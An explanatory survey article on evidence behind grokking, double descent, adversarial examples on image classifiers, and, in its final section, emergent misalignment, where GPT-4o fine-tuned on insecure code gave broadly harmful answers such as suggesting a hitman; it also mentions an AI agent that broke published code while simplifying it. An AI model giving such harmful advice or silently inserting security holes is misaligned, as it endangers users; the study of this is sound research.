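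They then replaced the softmax with a function that avoids such extreme numbers. Networks that had previously only overfitted now grokked without weight decay, while their weight norm rose. In another experiment, the team removed the part of each update that only scales the parameters up. This eliminated the delay, and one transformer reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

The apparent need for weight decay was therefore partly due to the way computers round numbers. Here the rounding error hid a phenomenon, whereas people who see a surprising result usually fear that an error produced it.

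Rounding can also cause spikes in the loss. In some long runs without weight decay, the loss stays near zero, then repeatedly shoots up and recovers. Some researchers had proposed that these spikes cause grokking. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, showed that the spikes disappear when 64-bit numbers are used just to calculate the loss. During softmax collapse the training signal is tiny, so Adam, the widely used training method in these runs, makes its steps more sensitive to it. When the missing signal returns, Adam takes a step about 50 times larger than the one before.

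In their runs on modular division, each spike came with a step up in test accuracy, which eventually reached 100%. The best-known run of Power and colleagues also used modular division, Adam and no weight decay, so rounding errors may have affected when its test accuracy rose.

To test whether networks still grok without the fault, Barron and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewrote the calculation to keep the small terms. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, all five of their networks still grokked, and did so faster. Their average test accuracy was 100%, compared with 94% for the standard code. Barron and colleagues also note that Nanda's and Varma's teams had used 64-bit numbers to reduce the problem, so the evidence from the cosine circuit doesn't depend on the fault.

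The repair code in an earlier version of the paper failed on some extreme inputs, apparently because an AI agent had simplified it for publication. The code that produced the results was unaffected.

### A proof in a simpler model

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a standard statistical method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of fixed features and uses weight decay. The proof shows that the model fits its training set early, that its test error stays high long afterwards, and that this error eventually becomes arbitrarily small. Earlier proofs had left out at least one of these stages. One showed that a model overfits after a single step and generalises later, but did not rule out that it begins to generalise at the second step.

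Their simplest case shows where the delay comes from. The correct answer is always zero, and the model has more parameters than training examples. Some combinations of parameters affect the answers on the training set, and training quickly brings these to zero. Other combinations don't affect those answers but cause errors on new examples. Only weight decay shrinks these, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of weight decay. They take about 6,900 steps to halve if ηλ is 0.0001, and about 69,000 if it is 0.00001. Weak enough weight decay can therefore make the delay arbitrarily long.

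The proof narrows the other explanations by showing that grokking can happen without learning new features, since the features in ridge regression are fixed. The experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows that it can also happen without weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) had already seen grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which make predictions from the similarity between examples. Several mechanisms probably produce the same kind of curve.

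### A test of the phase-transition claim

Researchers often compare grokking to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, point out that a steep curve doesn't justify the comparison. Physicists identify a transition by studying how the change varies with system size. At a real transition, the change becomes sharper as the system grows and happens at the same point across sizes, whereas a merely rapid change stays smooth at any size.

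The team used the modulus in modular addition as the measure of size. They trained networks with 13 moduli and 10 sizes of training set, using 50 seeds for each combination. At the end of training, they measured how far a few patterns dominated each network's internal activity. The change became sharper as the modulus grew, and it occurred at about the same point for all the moduli, when the training set contained about 39% of the table. The variation between seeds also peaked there, and the peak grew with the modulus. A formula in which the peak grows without limit fitted the data clearly better than one in which it levels off. A follow-up with moduli of up to 397 strengthened the result.

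Any of these checks could have contradicted the claim, so the results give it some support. However, the team considered only one simple formula for a smooth change and could not determine the type of transition.

The result is compatible with the gradual growth of the cosine circuit. Bi and colleagues found a sharp boundary in the amount of training data a network needs, whereas Nanda and colleagues followed a single network over time. A network can need a sharply defined amount of data and still learn gradually.

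### Curves that look like grokking

If several mechanisms can produce the same curve, the curve can't identify the mechanism. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in transformers that had to combine two facts. Such a network might learn that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, and then have to give the year Barack's wife was born. The training set contained 40,000 invented facts of this kind, each presented individually, along with questions that combined facts. These questions left out 2,000 of the facts, and the network was then tested on combined questions that used those 2,000.

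In the ordinary run, the network fitted its training set after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the team began to be able to decode the linking person's name from the network's middle layers. The network learned to use that name to find the final answer only after about a million steps.

The team then added combined questions in which the reserved facts appeared only as the second fact. The resulting curve still fitted the description of grokking, but this time the network's correct answers did not come from recovering the linking person in its middle layers. He and colleagues call such networks "fake grokked".

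The decoding method might have missed a linking name that the network stored in an unfamiliar form, so the team also tested the networks' behaviour after training them further on 2,000 new facts. The fake-grokked networks memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. Networks with the expected circuit could combine a new fact with an old one when the new fact came first, but not when it came second.

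## Double descent: evidence from exact theory

Double descent also occurs in linear regression, where researchers can calculate the test error exactly, without a training script that might contain a bug. Exact results are useful here because bad training could easily produce a similar peak in an experiment. Small networks are sensitive to their random starting parameters, so a few unlucky runs near the interpolation threshold might leave a bump in the test error.

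### Bias, variance and the textbook curve

Statisticians divide a model's average error on new examples into bias, variance, and noise that no model could predict. Bias measures how far the model's predictions are from the truth after averaging over many possible training sets. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one training set to another. Extra parameters reduce the bias but raise the variance, and adding the two gives the U-shaped error curve in textbooks.

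*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that double descent doesn't contradict the decomposition of error into bias and variance, which is a mathematical identity. The error curve is U-shaped only if variance keeps rising as the model grows. In double descent, variance rises until the interpolation threshold and then falls.

### What the experiments plotted

The simplest model Belkin and colleagues tested was a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer, so training changed only the second. When they trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, test error peaked at 10,000 random features, where the model was useless for telling digits apart. With many more features, it became more accurate than the best small model. They found similar curves for photographs, speech recordings and newsgroup posts.

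In their experiment with 4,000 digits, training adjusted both layers. Each unit in the middle layer adds 795 parameters, so the network reaches the threshold at only about 50 units. Below the threshold, the team started each network from the trained parameters of a smaller one, which made the results steadier. Above it, they started from random parameters. This change in procedure could have produced the peak, since both occur at the threshold. But the team also ran the experiment with random starts at every size, and the double descent was still clear, although the results were noisier.

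Nakkiran and colleagues tested larger, more modern networks. In their main example, they trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, at a range of widths. The training data was CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 15% of the labels wrong. Each network trained for 4,000 epochs, and the plotted curve averages five runs.

They found that test error can also peak as training time increases. A large network's test error falls at first, rises as the network gets close to fitting its training set, and falls again if training continues. For a medium-sized network that only just fits the training set by the end of training, test error follows an ordinary U-shaped curve. Test error can peak as the number of training examples increases too, which is why their translation networks sometimes did worse with more data.

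To cover all these cases, the team defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. Adding parameters or training for longer raises this number. The team conjectured that test error behaves oddly when the number is close to the size of the training set.

Wrong labels make the effect much stronger. The peak in training time appeared only when the team added wrong labels, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also adds them to reproduce it. The peak in model size depends less on them. With correct labels, ResNets had only a plateau on CIFAR-10 but a peak on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), two-layer networks trained on 4,000 correctly labelled digits had no peak, but one appeared when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. Belkin and colleagues had found a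 peak with the same number of digits and no added errors, so the details of training probably matter as well.

Nakkiran and colleagues think that wrong labels are just a convenient way to make a task harder to represent. The network would behave the same way if the wrong labels were not random but came from a fixed rule too complicated for it to learn.

### A case with an exact answer

In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) calculated the error of linear regression on both sides of the threshold. In their simplest case, each example is a list of p independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The value to predict is a weighted sum of these numbers plus random noise with variance σ². The squares of the true weights add up to r², the strength of the signal. The model estimates the p weights from n examples.

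If p is smaller than n, ordinary least squares gives a single best estimate. If p is larger, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and the model uses the minimum-norm solution, the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum. This choice is natural because gradient descent, the basic training method for neural networks, reaches the same solution when the weights start at zero.

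Let γ = p/n, the number of parameters per example. The excess error is the average squared error on new examples, not counting the noise in their answers. As p and n grow with γ fixed, the excess error approaches

σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1, and

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

The terms with σ² are the variance. The term with r² is the bias, which appears only above the threshold. There, n examples give information about only n of the p directions in weight space, so on average the model recovers a fraction n/p, or 1/γ, of the signal and misses the rest.

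With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the formula gives these values:

| Parameters per example (γ) | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

A model that learned nothing and always predicted zero would have an excess error of 1. Near the threshold, the fitted model's excess error is more than twice as large. Almost all of that error comes from noise, and it is infinite at γ = 1.

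### Why noise does so much damage at the threshold

When there are more examples than parameters, the model can't match every answer, so the noise in different answers partly cancels out. At the threshold, where the two numbers are equal, exactly one set of weights fits every answer, including its noise. Above the threshold, many sets fit, and the one with the smallest weights overall spreads the noise thinly over many weights.

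A model with one weight and one training example shows this. Suppose the input is 0.1 and noise makes the answer 0.5 too high. The weight must then be too high by 0.5/0.1 = 5 to fit that answer exactly.

If we add a second example, with an input of 1 and an answer that is also 0.5 too high, the least-squares weight is too high by (0.1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5)/(0.1² + 1²), or about 0.54. If we instead keep the single example and add a second weight, whose input is 1, the minimum-norm solution divides the noise between the two weights, adding 0.05 to one and 0.50 to the other. Either change reduces the error from noise about tenfold. However, the extra parameter also introduces the bias shown in the table, because one example can't determine two weights.

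With thousands of weights, the problem usually comes from a combination of weights that hardly affects any of the training answers. The singular values of the table of inputs measure how strongly each combination affects them. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) explains that the smallest singular values approach zero at the threshold, and that finding the solution in effect requires dividing by them, just as finding the single weight above required dividing by 0.1.

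Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that deep networks have a peak for the same reason, and one of their experiments supports this. They trained groups of five networks, gave each network its own random set of wrong labels, and combined the five networks' predictions by vote. Voting averages out errors that differ between networks, so it should help most where variance is highest, and it did help most near the threshold.

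### What the formula leaves out

In the worked example, the lowest error above the threshold is 0.75, at γ = 2. As γ increases further, the error rises back towards 1, and the lowest errors overall occur well below the threshold. In the experiments, by contrast, the largest models often did best.

The mismatch comes from the assumption that every input carries separate information, so a model with more inputs has more to learn from the same number of examples. Hastie and colleagues tried two more realistic assumptions. In one, the answer also depends on inputs that the model doesn't receive, so a larger model receives more of the relevant inputs. If the missing inputs matter enough, the lowest error occurs at a model size above the threshold. In the other, all the inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities, so each extra input helps the model estimate them. Error can then keep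 falling as the model grows, as it often does in neural networks.

The number of peaks also depends on the data. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* reports a single peak for a regression on 100 examples. More peaks appeared when the training set instead contained five copies of each example with some of the inputs shuffled.

A more serious limitation is that the regression's inputs are fixed, whereas a deep network learns its own features. Hastie and colleagues therefore claim a close correspondence only with lazy networks, which keep their initial features. The formula also describes only the end of training, so it can't explain a peak in test error partway through training.

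### Is the peak an artefact of the horizontal axis?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argued that some double descent curves join two different experiments. Their clearest example is the random forest. A decision tree sorts examples into groups called leaves, and it can't have more leaves than examples. Belkin and colleagues enlarged a single tree until it reached its maximum size, then added more trees and averaged their predictions, and they plotted both steps on one axis.

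Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying one quantity at a time. With the number of trees fixed, adding leaves produced either a U-shaped error curve or one that fell and levelled off. With the size of the trees fixed, adding trees only reduced the error. The second descent began where the experimenter switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and the team could move or remove the peak by switching earlier. In this case the peak is an artefact by the usual definition, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of what to plot.

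They made a similar argument about linear regression. Up to the threshold, each new parameter is one more number to fit to the answers. Beyond it, the model still fits only n numbers, and the additional inputs give it better combinations of inputs to work with. By controlling these two processes separately, they could again move the peak and even produce several peaks.

They then replaced the number of parameters with an effective number. In all the models they studied, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers. The effective number of parameters is n, the number of training examples, times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the inputs of interest. A model that averages the answers of the k most similar training examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so the squares add up to 1/k and the effective number is n/k. With 10,000 training examples, the effective number is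 10,000 if the model copies the nearest neighbour and 1,000 if it averages the nearest ten. When the team measured this number on test inputs and plotted error against it, the double descent curves folded back into ordinary U shapes.

This is an insight into what "model size" should mean, but anyone who chooses a linear regression model by its actual number of parameters will still see the peak. In the worked example, the effective number of parameters is n times the error from noise, divided by σ². With 100 examples, models with 50, 90, 110, 200 and 500 parameters have effective numbers of 100, 900, 1,000, 100 and 25. The measure is largest at the threshold because it captures how strongly noise in the training answers affects the predictions, which causes the peak.

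The switch in linear regression is also less arbitrary than the one in random forests, because it happens at γ = 1 unless someone deliberately changes the procedure. The objection is weak when the horizontal axis shows the number of examples, because the model stays the same throughout. Curth and colleagues limited their claims to other kinds of models and left open whether the argument applies to deep networks.

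### Removing the peak with a penalty

If enormous weights cause the peak, a penalty on large weights should remove it. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proved that it does in the simple regression model with ridge regression, where the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights. The best value of λ is pσ²/r², whatever the number of examples. With this value, more data never increases the expected error.

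The table applies their result to the worked example with 500 parameters, for which the best λ is 125. The figures are the limits for large models.

| Training examples | Excess error without a penalty | Excess error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 455 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 556 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Without the penalty, the error more than triples as the number of examples grows from 250 to 455, whereas with it the error falls at every step. The team also proved that larger models are never worse under the best penalty in a related regression setting, and they saw the same pattern in experiments with image networks. But they constructed a regression problem, with unusual inputs and uneven noise, in which more data still increases the error under the best penalty.

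Early stopping usually removes the peak too. In the earlier deep learning experiments, though, one set of ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels had a peak even when training stopped at the best moment. Still, Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that routine regularisation may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show double descent.

This does not make the peak an artefact, because a penalty changes the trained model, not just the plot of its error.

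### Predicting where the peak will be

If the peak in deep networks occurs at the interpolation threshold, anything that moves the threshold should also move the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by adding wrong labels, adding shifted and mirrored copies of the images, and using more examples. Each change makes the training set harder to fit, so the threshold moves to larger networks. The peak also moved to larger networks each time. A few badly trained networks would not produce such a consistent pattern.

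Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise from training images. Some researchers had seen a double descent peak in these models and others had not. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to diffusion models by solving a simplified version in which each of n images appears with m different samples of noise. The peak came when the number of parameters was proportional to nm, instead of n as in ordinary regression. In practice m is often about 2,000, which puts the peak at very large model sizes.

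The team then trained image networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small photographs of faces, using fixed noise samples. The peak appeared and moved to larger networks as n and m increased. But the second descent ended above the first minimum, because the largest networks were learning to reproduce their training images. With early stopping, large networks did best. The theory can therefore predict where the peak occurs in an unfamiliar setting, and cases where enlarging an unregularised model does more harm than good.

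### Did existing theory already explain it?

Wilson (2025) argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that double descent looked mysterious only because people judged it by the wrong theory. The usual measures of a model's complexity, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, depend on how well a family of models can fit arbitrary or random answers. Large networks can fit almost anything, so these measures give no useful guarantee about how they will perform on new data.

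Other guarantees, some of them decades old, depend on which solution training finds. One of them uses C, the number of bits needed to store the trained model after compression. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ))/2n).

The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If a network fits 50,000 examples perfectly and compresses to 1,000 bits, its test error is at most 8.4% with δ = 0.05. If it compresses only to 10,000 bits, the limit is 26%. Real networks are much harder to compress than this, but Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

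On this view, networks beyond the threshold all fit the training set about equally well, but the larger ones learn simpler solutions that compress better. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model could represent a complicated answer but favours a simple one when both fit. A polynomial with many powers of x has such a bias if higher powers carry a heavier penalty.

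Wilson also explains the second descent by effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine firmly. Wilson reports that this number rises up to the threshold and then falls, in both a ResNet and a linear model. Curth and colleagues had already objected that it does not fall beyond the threshold in linear regression, so it can't be the general explanation. The compression argument doesn't depend on effective dimensionality.

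A guarantee of this kind is also only an upper limit on the error. It can show that a very large network need not overfit, but the regression formula also shows that the error must peak, and where. Wilson also accepts that nobody fully knows why larger networks tend to reach more compressible solutions.

Wilson is nevertheless right that whether double descent seemed mysterious depended on the theory people had in mind. Anyone who measured complexity by counting parameters would have found it baffling, although, as Loog and colleagues noted, it had been shown in linear models as early as 1989. There is still no exact counterpart to the regression formula for deep networks that learn their own features, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes a complete theory as elusive.

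## Adversarial examples: evidence from transfer between networks

An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. When Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found the effect, he had no exact theory to check it against, like the one that exists for double descent in linear regression. The best early evidence that the effect wasn't peculiar to one network came from testing the altered images on other networks.

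### Two years in a drawer

In an interview with Scale AI, Szegedy dated the discovery to 2011. Szegedy considered writing a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks" but was "too lazy", and the examples went unpublished for almost two years. Then Wojciech Zaremba of New York University suggested a joint paper on several curious properties of neural networks. Some contributors dropped out, and the resulting paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), became known mostly for adversarial examples.

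Szegedy did not explain in the interview how the effect first came up. According to a second-hand account in course notes by Chadha (2020), *What are adversarial examples?*, Szegedy wanted to understand how an image classifier works, so he adjusted a picture of one object step by step until the network classified it as another. The picture hardly changed. Chadha remarks that anyone who tried this would think it was a bug.

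In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, recalls coining the term "adversarial examples". He has a 2012 e-mail that mentions Szegedy's work, which fits the early date. He also explains that few people would have cared sooner because, until about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that one more kind was not interesting. Battista Biggio and colleagues discovered similar attacks at about the same time and published theirs first.

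### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues reversed the usual training procedure, keeping the network's parameters fixed and adjusting the image. Given an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network classify x + r as l. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

where ‖r‖ is the size of the change and the loss is low when the network confidently gives the wrong class. The constant c sets how heavily size counts, and they tried different values to find a small change that still worked.

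They managed this for every image they tried, in every network. One of the networks was AlexNet, an image classifier, which labelled several randomly chosen photographs as ostriches after the changes. The average change across 64 photographs was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random changes reduce accuracy far less than designed ones. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made images of handwritten digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Designed changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

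### Other networks, other training data

Szegedy and colleagues thought it natural to expect that the exact changes would be a "random artifact" of one training run. If so, a network trained again from a different seed would have different weak spots, and a change designed for the first network would affect the second no more than random noise of the same size.

To test this, they split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. They then altered the test images so that A misclassified every one, and gave the altered images to B and C. The table shows how often each network was wrong.

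| Change to the test images | Network A | Network B (same data, different layers) | Network C (different data, same layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Designed for A, size 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Designed for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence. Network C was trained on none of A's training images, yet the enlarged changes made it misclassify images about 16 times as often as noise of the same size did. The smaller changes transferred much less well, probably because the search stops as soon as A gives the wrong answer, so a slight difference between the two networks is enough for C to classify the image correctly.

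Transfer was also uneven. In another experiment, changes designed for a network with 200 units per layer fooled one with 100 units per layer 20.3% of the time, but changes designed for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise fooled neither. Changes designed for the 100-unit network had no visible effect on a simple linear classifier with a very strong weight decay, which got 21.1% of the altered images wrong and 21.2% of the originals.

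The result makes chance a poor explanation and counts against a bug that affected only network A, but it can't exclude a mistake in code that all the networks shared. The independent work by Biggio's group and later results with quite different programs make such a mistake unlikely. Goodfellow notes that adversarial examples often transfer to methods that aren't neural networks, such as decision trees. He also cites an experiment in which Yanpei Liu and colleagues designed changes to fool four image networks at once. A fifth network, not used in the design, classified at most 6% of the altered images correctly.

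### Why networks share weak spots

Goodfellow first suspected that overfitting caused adversarial examples, according to *Lecture 16*, a set of notes on one of his talks. If each network overfits in its own way, different networks should make different mistakes. Instead, they often misclassified the same altered image, and even assigned it to the same wrong class. Adding the difference between an original image and its altered version to other images could also make the network misclassify them.

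KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* sets out Goodfellow's alternative explanation, that deep networks respond too linearly to their inputs. Suppose a classifier calculates a score by adding up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If we change every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If we choose the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

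Suppose a second classifier's weights have the same sign as the first's at 75% of the pixels. The change designed for the first classifier raises the second one's score by (7,500 − 2,500) × 0.01 = 50, which is half the original effect but still 50 times that of random noise. In a real example given by Goodfellow, two linear classifiers trained on different images of 3s and 7s learned similar weights.

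*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) argues that perhaps nobody should have expected networks to withstand small changes. Even ten million images leave big gaps in a space with a dimension for every pixel, and training doesn't control what the network does in those gaps, so "the network is doing exactly what it's designed to do". This could explain why weak spots exist, but not why networks trained on different images share them.

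### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the same adversarial examples can fool different networks because the networks learn the same real patterns in the data. In the title, a "bug" is a quirk of one trained network, not a mistake in its code, and a "feature" is any quantity calculated from an image, such as how furry the animal in it looks.

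With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and so helps predict the class. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed small change to every image. Furriness is probably robust. A faint texture that people can't see might be useful but not robust, because an attacker could reverse it without visibly altering the image.

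If such hidden features exist, a network should be able to learn from them alone. To test this, the team chose a wrong class for each training image and made a tiny change to the image that led an ordinary network to put it in that class. They then labeled the image with the wrong class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

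They made two versions of the training set. In one, they chose each image's wrong class at random. In the other, the true class determined the wrong one, so every dog might be labeled a cat. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images for CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
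| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels fixed by true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The random version has a possible weakness, because the changes may slightly strengthen features that people can see. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that this effect accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. It can't explain the result in the last row, where a network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats and would get nearly every ordinary image wrong. The tiny changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

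This also gives a reason why adversarial examples transfer, since two networks that learn the same hidden features will be vulnerable to the same changes. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues altered images to fool a ResNet-50, relabelled them, and trained five kinds of network on them. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

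Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that someone who could imperceptibly alter every training image, while leaving the labels correct, could make a network swap classes on ordinary images. Because the labels are symmetric, the network should give the shifted class 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10.

### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

Nakkiran argued mainly that the hidden-feature account explains only some adversarial examples. To find ones it doesn't explain, he trained ten more networks from different seeds and searched for changes that would fool the target network but not the other ten. The search minimised the target's loss on the wrong class plus the average loss of the other ten on the right class.

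Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, shifting each true class to the next one in the list. The table compares the usual attack with his when each pixel can change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

| Result | Usual attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelled training, gives the correct class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
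| After relabelled training, gives the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's changes fooled the target network just as well but almost never transferred to other networks. A new network trained on the changed images learned nothing useful from the changes. It learned to recognise the visible objects and give them the shifted labels.

Even with the usual attack, the new network gave the shifted class more often than the correct one. With a different limit on the size of the changes, it gave the correct class 33.2% of the time and the shifted class 27.3%. The attack therefore affects how strongly hidden features outweigh visible ones.

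Nakkiran also built a task that he argued had no hidden features to exploit. Each image was all black or all white, with pixel values close to −1 or +1 and slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule could withstand pixel changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 examples was so fragile that changes of 0.01 flipped its predictions on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the training set, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

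Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They replied that they had claimed only that enough adversarial examples come from useful features for the problem to remain after people fix the quirks of individual networks, not that all of them do. They added that Nakkiran's examples supported the link between transfer and hidden features, because a new network learned nothing from the ones that failed to transfer.

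### Robustness in 2026

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) later reproduced both results in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with accuracies of 62.0% for random wrong labels and 33.4% for fixed ones. With changes designed not to transfer, the accuracies fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing.

They also measured how common each kind is. For every successful attack on one network, they measured how much the altered image changed the outputs of four other networks trained from different seeds. They divided this change by the typical difference in outputs between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 suggests that the attack changed features that all the networks use, and a score near 0 suggests that it relied on a quirk of the attacked network.

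When attacks could change each pixel by only one brightness step, 64.3% of the successful ones scored below 0.1, compared with only 0.2% at eight steps. Quirks therefore matter most for the weakest attacks, and stronger attacks mainly exploit shared features. Examples that rely on quirks are also easier to disrupt. After small random rotations, crops and colour changes, the target classified about 86% of the non-transferring examples correctly, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong class 95% of the time.

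The main defence is adversarial training, which searches for a harmful change to each training image and then trains the network on the altered image. In the experiments by Crawford and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 94.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 0.7% under an eight-step attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under that attack to 61.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 87.8%. With 16 steps, the defended network's accuracy fell to 14.2%. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, gives 50% to 70% as the usual range of accuracy for defended networks under attacks of the kind used in training.

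If all mistakes are equally serious, these figures mean that the defended network is the better choice only when attackers alter more than about 9% of its inputs. Below that share, the defense causes more errors on unaltered images than it prevents on altered ones.

Goodfellow calls tests limited to small pixel changes a toy game that is useful for basic research but doesn't model real security problems. Real attackers don't have to start from a clean image or keep their changes small, and they can reuse any input that works.

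## Emergent misalignment: evidence from control models and replications

The main evidence for emergent misalignment comes from control models, for which researchers change one feature of the fine-tuning data. No theory predicted emergent misalignment, and a large language model is far too complicated for anyone to work out its full algorithm the way Nanda and colleagues did for a small network that adds.

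### The experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. One request was for a function that copies a file. The code in the answer copied the file and then let every user of the computer read, change and run the copy.

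After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks, as the team expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband should consider hiring a hitman. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the figure was about 50%.

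### Scoring the answers with an AI judge

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* used GPT-4o to score the models' answers. Following the instructions in the paper's supplement, GPT-4o rated how well each answer fit human values, from 0 (totally misaligned) to 100 (totally aligned). It separately rated whether the answer made sense as a reply (coherence), so a cruel or false answer could still be coherent.

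The team discarded answers with a coherence score below 50, because a damaged model can produce alarming nonsense. It counted the remaining answers as misaligned if their alignment score was below 30.

A judge model assigns a probability to each score it might give, and the team used the probability-weighted average of these scores. Suppose the judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 20 and 40% to a score of 40. The average is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 28, so the answer counts as misaligned. If the team had instead sampled one score from these probabilities, the same answer would have counted as misaligned only 60% of the time.

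The instructions encourage the judge to find harm by presenting the request as coming from someone who is worried about the model and doesn't want to miss any harmful cases. This may raise the rates, but it can't explain the difference between 20% and 0%, because the judge had the same instructions for both models.

The choice of questions matters more. The team also chose 48 further questions in advance, to check that the effect wasn't limited to the first eight. On these, the rates were around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. The *Peer Review File*, Nature's record of the exchange between the referees and the team, shows that this drop troubled one referee. The team replied with much higher rates for GPT-4.1 and argued that the exact rate matters less than the existence of the effect. That is reasonable, but it means that the 20% figure doesn't indicate how often such a model would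 misbehave in ordinary use.

The same referee asked whether the effect depended on a high temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random. The team tested GPT-4o at several lower temperatures and found misaligned answers at all of them.

### What each control rules out

Fine-tuning on any data can damage a model. To test whether such damage explained the misalignment, the team fine-tuned other models on similar requests answered with secure code. These models did not become misaligned, unlike those trained on insecure code. The control also makes many bugs an unlikely explanation, because a fault in the fine-tuning service, the test script or the judge would probably have affected both groups.

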